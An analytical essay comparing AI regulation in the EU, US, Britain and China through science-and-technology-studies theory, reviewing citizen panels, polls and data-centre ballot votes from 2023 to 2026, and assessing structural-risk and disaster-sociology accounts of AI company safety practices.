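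Because of these visions, the two countries interpreted the same accidents differently. To Americans, Three Mile Island suggested that the regulator had failed at its main task. South Korean officials saw reactors as part of the country's development and kept building them after Chernobyl. Imaginaries explain only part of the difference, because American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island as costs rose and demand slowed.

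A scandal in South Korean biology is better evidence that national ambition affects how people judge science. The celebrated researcher Hwang Woo-Suk had fabricated results on cloned human embryos. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling report in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* that even after his misconduct came to light, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology.

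A national imaginary may still leave out the views of many people in the country. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* describes Buan, a rural town in south-western Korea that the government chose for a nuclear waste repository in 2003. Residents had their own ideas of a good life, which had little influence on national nuclear policy. In February 2004 they organised a vote in which more than 90 per cent opposed the repository, and the government eventually put it elsewhere.

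### Fourteen documents about the future of AI

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for such visions in the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They analysed 14 official documents from 2017 to 2021, including a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, two Pentagon strategies and China's 2017 development plan. They read each one closely, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how these combined into a story.

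All four governments said much the same thing about AI. They said that it would transform society whatever anyone did, that international competition made it necessary to adopt it, and that national leaders had to take charge because the outcome was uncertain. But they hoped for very different societies. France promised "AI for humanity", Germany wanted to strengthen its industry, the United States relied on private enterprise and military strength, and China hoped AI would help the state govern and keep society stable. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that heavy government spending on such visions makes them harder to abandon.

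Governments write AI strategies to promote AI, so it is not surprising that these sounded alike. Bareis and Katzenbach also chose to focus more on the rhetoric than on the content of the policies. But the story they identified matters for race dynamics, because a government that describes the race as inevitable does not need to explain why it joined.

The shared story has lasted better than some of the national differences. In February 2025 Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris and used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment. He also called for simpler European rules. France still promised AI for humanity, but that promise no longer set it apart.

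### Who must prove what about AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much as Rasmussen's team did. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and classifies others, such as hiring, lending and policing, as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must assess its risks, keep evidence for the authorities and declare that the system complies, usually based on the developer's own checks. Chatbot developers must disclose to users that they are talking to a machine, and developers of most other software have no new obligations.

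Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess "systemic" risks and answer to the European Commission. The Act defines these risks broadly, but the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 names only four that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Job displacement is not among them. The Act classifies programs that choose which workers to dismiss as high-risk, but replacing workers does not by itself make a program high-risk.

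European legislators kept the tiers in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, but postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies therefore have longer before they must prove anything under the high-risk rules. The amendment also banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Europeans disagreed about these categories when the Commission proposed them. The political scientist Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft Act in 2023 and, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, found that companies, campaigners and others described their concerns about AI in different and often conflicting ways. They disagreed about what AI is, how far the law should steer technology, and whether legislators should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with the legislators.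 The responses show that Europeans had no single vision of AI, though they came from people and organisations with the time to answer a consultation.

The Act's supporters often present it as a defence of fundamental rights. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that rights language mostly provides cover for tools that manage systemic risks and keep institutions stable. They support this by comparing European and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, labour and misinformation. The Act's wording cannot prove that the cover is deliberate, but they are right that a law presented to citizens in terms of rights often works through risk assessments.

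In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a plan published that July, *Winning the Race*, the White House told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It did so because the new administration did not want these harms on the list, not because anyone had recalculated their probability.

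American states passed one AI law in 2016 and more than 130 by 2024, by the count that Migineishvili and colleagues cite. Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The states are not hostile to AI. Migineishvili and colleagues scored 18 state committee reports from 0 to 2 on how fully each discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. Out of a possible 36 points, government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risks in agriculture. Yet 15 of the 18 committees listed responsible governance as an aim.

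Most American companies can release an AI system without first persuading a public authority that it is safe, and people it harms can then sue. This fits an older pattern that Jasanoff (2002) described in *Citizens At Risk*, in which American policy treats risk as a threat to an individual's health, property or well-being. It is less suited to dealing with losses that people suffer together, such as damage to a community. Parents who believe that a chatbot contributed to their child's death have sued its maker, but a worker lawfully replaced by software usually has no case.

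Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators for each sector, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. Specialists at the government's AI Security Institute also test the most capable models, with access that companies give voluntarily. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. A trusted expert body fits Jasanoff's account of Britain well. The institute's staff can judge how dangerous a model is, but no British body has the task of judging whether the country needs that model.

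China puts more of the burden of proof on companies before release. Under rules from 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. Under a 2024 standard, the company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its chatbot should answer 90 per cent of them acceptably. The standard is largely about political content, including anything that might undermine the state.

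China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers faulty models, misuse and loss of control. The revised version also warns that AI may reduce demand for traditional labour and lower the value of labour relative to capital, technology and data. China's official list of risks therefore includes the question of who gains from AI, which has almost no place in the federal American one. But listing a concern does not by itself let people argue about it. Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, and the framework gives them no way to press the point.

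| | Who must show what, and to whom | What mainly counts as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of high-risk systems and the largest models assess them and keep evidence for regulators | Harm to health, safety and rights, and a few catastrophic dangers |
| United States | Few general federal duties before release; injured people must prove their case in court | Threats to national security, and falling behind China |
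| Britain | Companies obey each sector's rules and let the institute test models voluntarily | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime |
| China | Providers of public chatbots satisfy the state before release | Political instability, misuse, loss of control and, on paper, job loss |

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on civic epistemology to recommend that governments explain AI rules in forms their own public already trusts, with plain rulebooks, published reasons and regular public forums. People would probably find such rules easier to understand and contest. But if a country's customary forms don't address the purpose of a technology, rules that follow them won't either.

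### How much does culture explain?

National types can easily become stereotypes, and STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics* reports that Jasanoff took care not to label the three countries. In *Restoring reason*, she wrote that people in the same country do not all share a single way of knowing. Her example was India after Bhopal, where victims, officials and the company never agreed on what counted as proof.

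Interviews about AI support this caution. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) spoke to 40 experts, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. German officials and campaigners tended to see regulation as a strength in the global race, while people in industry wanted looser rules. Some interviewees in Germany and the United States opposed more dramatic visions of AI and described it as a tool that people control. Chinese interviewees hoped AI would solve social problems, but some criticised a technology culture that favours quick returns over preventing long-term harm. The researchers could not interview journalists or campaigners in China, so they probably heard less disagreement there than exists.

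The bigger problem for cultural explanations is that policies change quickly. Britain took 15 months to turn a safety institute into a security institute, and the United States abandoned Biden's reporting rules in about the same time. Neither country's culture can have changed much over those months. Reversals also happened before AI. In *Citizens At Risk*, Jasanoff noted that European countries were slower than the United States to regulate airborne lead and ozone-destroying gases, but later cut sulphur pollution faster. The view that Europeans are cautious and Americans bold does not fit the earlier period.

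Jasanoff could answer that culture explains how countries make decisions better than it explains what they decide. AI policy gives this some support, since American presidents changed it by executive order and then prepared to fight the states in court, Britain gave an expert body a new task, and the European Union amended a statute. But the theory becomes harder to test if it allows any outcome. In her biotechnology study, Bush's restriction on stem cell research did not fit the American enthusiasm for innovation. Jasanoff explained it well, but by his need to keep anti-abortion voters rather than by culture.

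Institutions may also explain some of the differences that Jasanoff attributes to culture. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares AI governance in the European Union, the United States and China, draws on a school of political science that traces policy differences to institutions, norms and earlier decisions that are hard to reverse. An American official who expects a lawsuit has a reason to prefer numbers, whatever the public thinks of them. Jasanoff includes such institutions in her idea of political culture, so evidence for one explanation usually supports the other too.

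The influence of lobbying is easier to separate from that of culture. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the general models behind chatbots. Mistral, a French start-up advised by the former digital minister Cédric O, and the German company Aleph Alpha had campaigned against such rules. France had promised AI for humanity and Germany had a reputation for strict laws, but both governments defended companies they hoped would compete with American ones. The Act kept some binding rules for these models, so the companies won only part of what they wanted. Industry was influential in Jasanoff's cases too. By her account, the American policy of 1986 followed an agreement between university biologists and the companies promoting biotechnology.

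Strategic rivalry is the hardest alternative explanation to address in a comparison that treats countries as separate cases. Each government now justifies its AI policy partly by pointing to what the others are doing, and the European Union defended its 2026 delay partly as help for companies competing abroad. American and Chinese officials may give their publics very different reasons for keeping up, and civic epistemology can help explain those reasons. It cannot explain why both think they have to keep up, because that depends on how each expects the other to act.

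## What happened when publics were asked about AI, 2023–2026

Governments defend their AI policies by pointing to their rivals, which doesn't show what their own citizens want. STS scholars predict that citizens who were free to set the question would ask what AI is for, who controls it and who gains, as well as how dangerous it is. The focus groups on GM crops that Brian Wynne helped to run broadly fitted this prediction. Since 2023 there have been enough panels, surveys and votes on AI to test it again, although hardly any let people set the question.

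Wynne distinguishes invited from uninvited participation. When a government or company invites people to a panel or consultation, it chooses the question. Uninvited participants act on their own initiative, through protests, lawsuits or campaigns, usually because an official decision has provoked them. Wynne argues that an invitation nearly always comes with assumptions about what matters. At a Royal Society meeting in London, for instance, citizens could question scientists about the technical side of GM crops, but the organisers ruled out challenges to the scientists' claims about the benefits as "not scientific".

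Some people fall between the two categories. *Dis-inviting the Unruly Public* (de Saille 2015), based on research with well-informed British activists, found that officials can label awkward people "unruly", exclude them, and still appear to be consulting the public as a whole. Stilgoe thinks new bodies governing AI show a similar presumption when they claim "to know and take care of public concerns".

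### Rules for a chatbot, 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose the rules for an AI chatbot. Participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then compared a model trained on this list with one trained on its own list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on balanced and objective answers, and the model trained on it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability.

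Unlike most consultations, the exercise had a small effect on a commercial product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the participants could decide only how a chatbot should behave. A proposal that Anthropic stop building chatbots could not have been used as a training principle.

### Sixty Belgians, 2024

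The Belgian foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians, drawn by lot, met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024. The ministry asked them how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years.

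Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They report that the questions took the development of AI for granted, so whether to develop it was outside the panel's scope. The organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. Most invited experts talked about AI's promise, although some warned about deepfakes.

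The participants nevertheless raised several of the questions that STS scholars would expect. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), which the Belgian presidency published, they wrote that AI should help workers without replacing them, and that a few mostly foreign companies had the power to decide AI's direction, which could endanger democracy. They suggested taxing profits from the use of AI and exploring a universal basic income. They also wanted regulators to weigh the environmental impact of each use of AI against its value to society, with financial penalties to deter "useless applications". This last proposal questions the purpose of particular products, but not of AI as a whole. In a poem in the introduction, one participant accepted that a world without AI was gone.

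Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", or making existing policy look as though it came from citizens. They have some evidence, since the Belgian panel also called for more investment, faster decisions and a Europe able to compete with other major powers, much as the organisers had. But the charge better fits another panel they observed, in which the European Commission asked 150 people in 2023 what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Only one of that panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. The Belgian panel was much more critical of the companies, and it raised the question of who owns AI without being asked. Its participants admitted that they had no fully developed view on ownership, and proposed a separate citizens' panel on it.

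The panel had little visible influence on decisions. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. The ministry hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which European leaders adopted two months after the panel's last weekend. A statement published by Press Club Brussels conceded that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. The panel wanted the law to treat deepfakes as high-risk. The EU later banned apps that make non-consensual sexual images, which partly meets this demand, but the panel probably had little to do with the ban.

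### California asks about work, 2026

In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opened Engaged California, a state programme for public discussion, to every resident for a discussion of AI and work. The programme asked participants whether entry-level jobs would disappear, whether the wage gap would widen and whether anyone could trust work done by AI (Engaged California, 2026). It also asked a general question about ethics and privacy. Over 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

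The most popular themes went well beyond work. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One person asked for openness about data centres, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box".

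The participants changed the subject, which is fairly good evidence for the STS prediction, but they mostly changed it to control and harm. None of the three themes concerns whether anyone needs more powerful AI, or who should receive the money it makes. The evidence is also indirect, because the themes come from a press release by the governor's office and a language model sorted and summarised the comments, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*.

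The governor's office said the results would help guide policy and add to existing AI laws. The best known of these laws, on safety frameworks, dates from 2025, so the exercise cannot have influenced it.

### What people tell pollsters

Other surveys of Californians produced different results because they asked different questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked about a list of AI risks and so produced a ranking, with concern highest about privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. In another survey of 1,400 people, 59 per cent worried that AI would benefit only wealthy corporations, and almost half thought it was advancing too quickly. The advocacy group TechEquity commissioned this survey (MacArthur Foundation, *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*).

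The most detailed recent evidence on jobs is British. The polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 adults in April 2026, along with separate samples of young people, students and employers. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work, study finds* (2026) gives these results for the general public:

| View | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| AI will mainly benefit wealthy investors and large companies | 65% |
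| AI will cause widespread unemployment | 57% |
| AI will destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% |
| Society will share the benefits fairly | 7% |
| The government should regulate AI companies closely, even if this slows development | 66% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a tax for retraining | 53% |

More people expected an unfair distribution of the gains than expected mass unemployment. Most employers agreed, with 58 per cent also expecting investors and large companies to benefit most. They disagreed more about the remedy, with 43 per cent opposing the retraining tax. Another 36 per cent said companies should be free to keep the financial gains from AI. Worry about the economy was also much more common than worry about one's own job. Among workers, 69 per cent were concerned about the economic impact of job losses, but 55 per cent were not worried about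 losing their own job to AI.

These were closed questions, in which people choose from listed answers. They show that most Britons agree that the gains will be unequal, but not that they would have raised the subject themselves. The answers about regulation also don't show what people want it to achieve. Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute at King's, concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Bobby Duffy, who directs the policy institute that worked on the same survey, thought the public's instinct was to move more carefully. Duffy's reading fits the answers better, since two-thirds of the public accepted slower development in exchange for close regulation.

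A survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland was followed by a 40-person citizens' assembly in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the assembly's 20 proposals. The organisers' summary mentions heavy use of AI and serious concern about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. An ordinary risk assessor would recognise all of these concerns, which suggests that people do not always ask about ownership and purpose.

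### The data centre votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other internet services. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Neither technology companies nor the federal government had asked Americans whether they wanted more data centres, but local law often lets residents put a question on the ballot by collecting signatures.

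| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Public vote required for some projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Defeated |
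| Rezoning or other steps that would have helped a project | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of some developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 votes were advisory. Ohio accounted for 21, so the results mostly reflect one state. The places that voted were not typical either, since people usually collect signatures where residents are angry. However, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which suggests that opposition was more widespread (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

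Voters who opposed the projects talked about electricity bills, water, noise, land use and the strain on the local grid. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists local control and the speed of AI's expansion among the objections. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, as saying that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney connects the votes with a longer campaign by Black environmental groups, including those that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis. These groups want a say in whether a polluting facility gets built in their community, as well as protection from its pollution.

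### Concerns that AI risk frameworks omit

AI companies' safety frameworks do not track water use or household electricity bills, and the *International AI Safety Report* no longer covers the environment, so the voters raised concerns that the main AI risk documents leave out. But water shortages and noise are hazards that a regulator could quantify. A risk analyst could fairly say that the frameworks should cover more hazards, and that the votes are not evidence against risk assessment itself.

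The measures themselves are better evidence for the STS argument than the voters' stated reasons. Grove City, Ohio, set thresholds much as an AI company does. Bonatesta reports limits of 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power and half a million gallons of water a day. An AI company adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but Grove City has to ask its voters when a project crosses one. The voters can then refuse for any reason, including that they see no point in the project. Janesville, Wisconsin, similarly requires a public vote on any proposed data centre that will cost more than $450 million, a threshold based on the project's scale and not its danger.

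Voters' stated reasons may also be misleading because local government controls only some of what they might object to. A town in Ohio can refuse land, but it can't tell OpenAI what to train or make an employer share the savings from automation. Someone who objects to AI because it threatens their job therefore has good reason to talk about water. Private utilities did much the same in the 1930s when they opposed public dams by attacking the Army engineers' arithmetic. But many voters may have meant what they said, and may be happy to use a chatbot whose data centre is in another county. The results can't show how many voters were in each group, and no ballot measure was about AI itself.

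Uninvited participation also has organisers. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which implies that officials put many of the others on the ballot. Campaigners who write a measure choose its wording, just as a ministry chooses a panel's questions, and voters can only answer yes or no. Unlike a panel's answers, though, most of the votes were binding. A company that loses in one town can still build in the next, so the votes affected where data centres go more than how many get built.

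### How far to trust the answers

Sixty Belgian or 40 Swiss participants are too few to show how common a view is, though choosing people by lot brings in some who would never attend a public meeting. California had far more participants, but they volunteered. The state held a lottery for a later stage, but the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* indicates that it drew from people who had already volunteered. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer, and a lottery among volunteers does not correct that.

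Small groups also depend heavily on what the organisers tell them. The Belgian participants wrote that AI would eliminate 7 per cent of jobs and attributed the figure to the International Monetary Fund, but it probably comes from a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate for the United States. At the European panel on virtual worlds, the organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the car maker Renault without warning participants that it was one-sided. A troupe of comedians answered participants' questions alongside the experts, and on the final weekend one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

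That participant could not have judged how secure a virtual world is, and a panel could not judge whether a new AI model can break into a bank. Even Collins and Evans, who wanted to keep technical questions for people with the relevant expertise, would agree that these limits are no reason to exclude anyone from deciding whether Europe should pay for virtual worlds. Rather than expecting citizens to arrive with well-developed plans for energy or medicine, Wynne expects them to question the people who have such plans, which they can do only if someone gives them honest answers in time.

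Many organisers want public participation because it makes a technology easier to introduce. Hetan Shah (2026), who heads the British Academy, argues in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* that AI needs a "social licence", and cites the British backlash against GM food as a warning. Shah also recalls Care.data, a plan to link GP records with hospital data, which collapsed because its sponsors thought it too obviously good to need discussion. The practical argument is sound, and Shah does want the public to ask in whose interests AI is developed. But organisers who want participation in order to win public acceptance have little use for a panel that rejects the technology.

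The political theorist Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, which Petit and Oleart endorse. A panel chosen by lot asks everyone else to defer to a few strangers, while trade unions and political parties, which people can join, are left out. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," Lafont wrote. Ireland partly addressed this problem when a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion and the government put the change to a referendum in 2018, leaving the decision to the whole electorate.

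In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (September 2026) proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The Belgian ministry never asked its panel that question. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, wants such assemblies to have a formal place in international negotiations. Sixty people could probably discuss the speed of AI development as sensibly as they discussed monopolies. But no world electorate exists to ratify their answer, and the governments and companies that would have to carry it out are themselves racing to develop AI.

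## Does the structural framing already answer the critique?

Structural-risk researchers can fairly say that much of the STS critique does not apply to them. Wynne and Jasanoff criticised experts who assessed a reactor or a crop and ignored the institutions around it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the same narrowness when they asked analysts to look beyond malicious users and careless engineers. Kulveit and colleagues wrote mainly about economies, states and cultures, and argued that the danger would remain even if every AI system obeyed its operator. Structural-risk researchers have also been explaining since 2019 why companies and governments are racing to develop AI, and anyone who wants citizens to decide the pace of development needs that explanation.

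Work on AI risk has also begun to borrow from the sociology of disasters, which studies why competent organisations fail.

### Disasters without villains

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies may drift towards disaster however capable their systems become. They take the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Because those flights had all returned safely, NASA gradually came to accept the erosion. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that the rings might fail in the cold. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but the engineers now had to prove that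 this one was unsafe, and they could not. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People who believe they are being careful slowly change their idea of what careful means, without anyone having to break a rule or act in bad faith.

Barkett and colleagues find four conditions behind the *Challenger* and Three Mile Island accidents and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Managers under pressure to deliver see safety work as delay. They treat past success as evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Regulators grow too close to the companies they regulate. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled concerns raised by their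 own engineers.

Barkett and colleagues see all four conditions at the leading AI companies, which write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. Each model that a company releases without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that do not report to the managers under pressure to release, independent investigators who publish in full, and a rule that a company must produce evidence of safety before each wider release. This rule would shift the burden of proof, as Beck wanted.

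The evidence for drift is weaker for AI companies than for the historical cases. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters they chose cannot show how often the same conditions do no harm, and that revised safety policies and the resignations of safety researchers could mean that companies are learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest checking whether a company changes its policy when it discovers something about safety or loosens it when competition increases. Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite looks more like drift, because the company justified dropping its unconditional promise to pause by pointing to what other developers might do. But one revision proves little, and a company that explains a change in public is behaving better than NASA did.

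Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions from the opposite camp. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They think AI safety researchers rely too much on technical fixes, and they reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. In their account, people usually know about a hazard before it causes a disaster, but organisations have social, political and economic reasons not to act. They find the same habits in AI companies, which are always in a hurry and quick to blame whoever was closest to an accident. Talk of an "AI race" encourages the hurry. As an example of the blame, if a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, people blame the nurse whose job was to check it.

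Kroll and colleagues also warn that an organisation can appoint official critics without listening to them. Experiments on group decisions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is part of the procedure. A social scientist whom an AI company hires to ask awkward questions could easily have as little effect.

There is much common ground here with STS, and Jasanoff cited Vaughan's book in 2003. But she cited it among American studies that often trace technological failures to avoidable error, especially by large organisations, and she contrasted these with Beck's more troubling view that modern societies produce danger by working normally. An organisation that learned all of Vaughan's lessons would build its products more safely but might still build something that nobody needs.

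The sociology of disasters can also address that question. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, and concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power. Barkett and colleagues cite Perrow's theory, but their recommendations go no further than letting a safety team stop the release of a particular model.

### Pressures and the people who yield to them

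Structural writers have changed the subject of risk analysis more than its form, since many still describe a hazard and look for ways to reduce it. Kilian, for instance, recommends resilient institutions and adaptable governance to help societies cope with the rapid spread of AI. Wynne complained that officials confined public debate to the downstream effects of a technology.

These writers also tend to describe pressures, whereas a critic would name the people who yield to them. Kulveit and colleagues write that "decision-makers at all levels" will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who do not. That may be accurate for thousands of firms choosing whether to automate their offices, but it is less accurate for the training of the most capable models, which a few well-known people decide on. Citizens who want to object need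 to know who those people are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If they do, they leave out the possibility that somebody will interrupt it.

The comments under Krueger's 2023 post about accidents and misuse show how much the wording matters. One commenter thought that replacing "accident" would shift the message from saying that a risk might happen to saying that particular entities are "bringing that risk on all of us". Krueger wrote in another reply that people who coordinated effectively could forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely, so a structural account does have room for refusal.

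But Krueger also advised people to concentrate on extinction rather than lesser abuses of AI, because discussion of those abuses "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". This is sensible advice for anyone trying to get rivals to sign a treaty. It also narrows the discussion in the way Wynne described, except that Krueger did it deliberately and gave a reason.

The people choosing the questions are still mostly experts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion, but they did not suggest asking the public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the severity and likelihood of a list of risks. The list includes the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, which Rasmussen's team would not have considered. It also includes competition between developers, but only because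 a race makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, so a race to build safe systems that nobody had asked for would not count.

The experts rated each risk under two futures, one in which companies and governments carry on as they do now and one in which they adopt "pragmatic mitigations". A decision not to build some of these systems is hard to fit into either.

A developer can also acknowledge structural risk and then set it aside, as Shah and colleagues openly did for Google DeepMind in 2025. They called governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work they described. They also wrote that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that society should decide it.

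An STS scholar who thinks companies should not settle political questions can hardly object that Google DeepMind declined to settle them. But the company does not wait for society to answer them before it trains its next model, so its own judgment stands until somebody with authority overrules it.

### Jasanoff's four questions

The table shows how far four works on structural risk address Jasanoff's questions about purpose, vulnerability, distribution and learning. "Asked" means the writers pursue the question, and "touched on" means they only mention it. The marks are a matter of judgment, so each comes with the passage it is based on.

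| | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Kilian | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | Absent. They start from AI's "profound benefits" and discuss how to limit its risks | Touched on. One section sets out benefits such as higher living standards and faster science | Touched on. Incentives and rivalry explain why firms and states adopt AI | Touched on. They fear economic growth "disconnected from human needs" |
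| Who will be hurt? | Touched on. One sentence lists monopoly, labour displacement and lost privacy | Touched on. They limit the paper to harm on the scale of "humanity" | Touched on. Examples include teenagers and voters influenced by social media | Asked. People lose their wages, then their influence, and perhaps basic necessities |
| Who benefits? | Touched on. AI may favour "big companies" | Touched on. "Growing inequalities" appear in a list of problems outside the paper's scope | Touched on. Kilian reports LeCun's fear that closed models benefit only "a select few" | Touched on. They mention power gathering in a few hands, then turn to power passing to AI systems |
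| How can we know? | Asked. Effects are "very hard to predict", so historians and social scientists should help | Asked. They discuss how to act before the evidence is clear | Asked. Kilian proposes scenarios, simulations and foresight | Asked. They want to estimate lost influence, which a booming economy could hide |

All four works deal seriously with uncertainty, but none does more than touch on what AI is for. The row on benefits is more surprising, because power is central to the idea of structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues point out that other researchers already write about wealth and power becoming concentrated among a few people, which is a fair reason to study something else. But the owners of AI companies would gain a great deal before any power passed to machines, and they are the people a government could tax or regulate.

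The marks in the bottom row are too generous. Jasanoff's question about knowledge was partly about whose explanations count, since people with little power often see the causes of a failure differently from those in charge. Simulations, economic indicators and historians do not answer that. If the row uses the question in her sense, most of its marks should be "touched on".

This is a demanding test for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short article, which set out to correct one mistake and did. It is no longer fair to say that people who worry about AI catastrophe think only about faulty machines and malicious people. But that correction doesn't answer Jasanoff's question about purpose, because a writer can describe every incentive behind a race without discussing whether its goal is worth pursuing.

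### What the critics leave out

Critics within STS have accused their colleagues of neglecting the things structural writers study. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked constructivist studies of technology. A typical study follows the groups who argued over the design of early bicycles until one design won. Winner objected that constructivists say little about how a technology affects people's lives after that. He also thought that they consider only the groups with a voice in the argument, overlook deeper economic and cultural patterns, and avoid taking a position on which technologies are good.

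Kulveit and colleagues meet Winner's standard better than a constructivist who shows only that a language model could have turned out differently, because they describe both structure and consequences. Winner's complaint about constructivists fits Beck, Wynne and Jasanoff less well, since all three wrote about power and harm.

Winner was also critical of risk analysis. In a 1986 essay that Jasanoff cites, he advised critics of a technology to be wary of arguing about risk. He compared such arguments to the tar baby of the folk tale, which traps anyone who hits it. He noted that "risk" suggests a gamble someone takes in the hope of gain. That description fits an AI company's investors better than the call-centre workers its product will replace.

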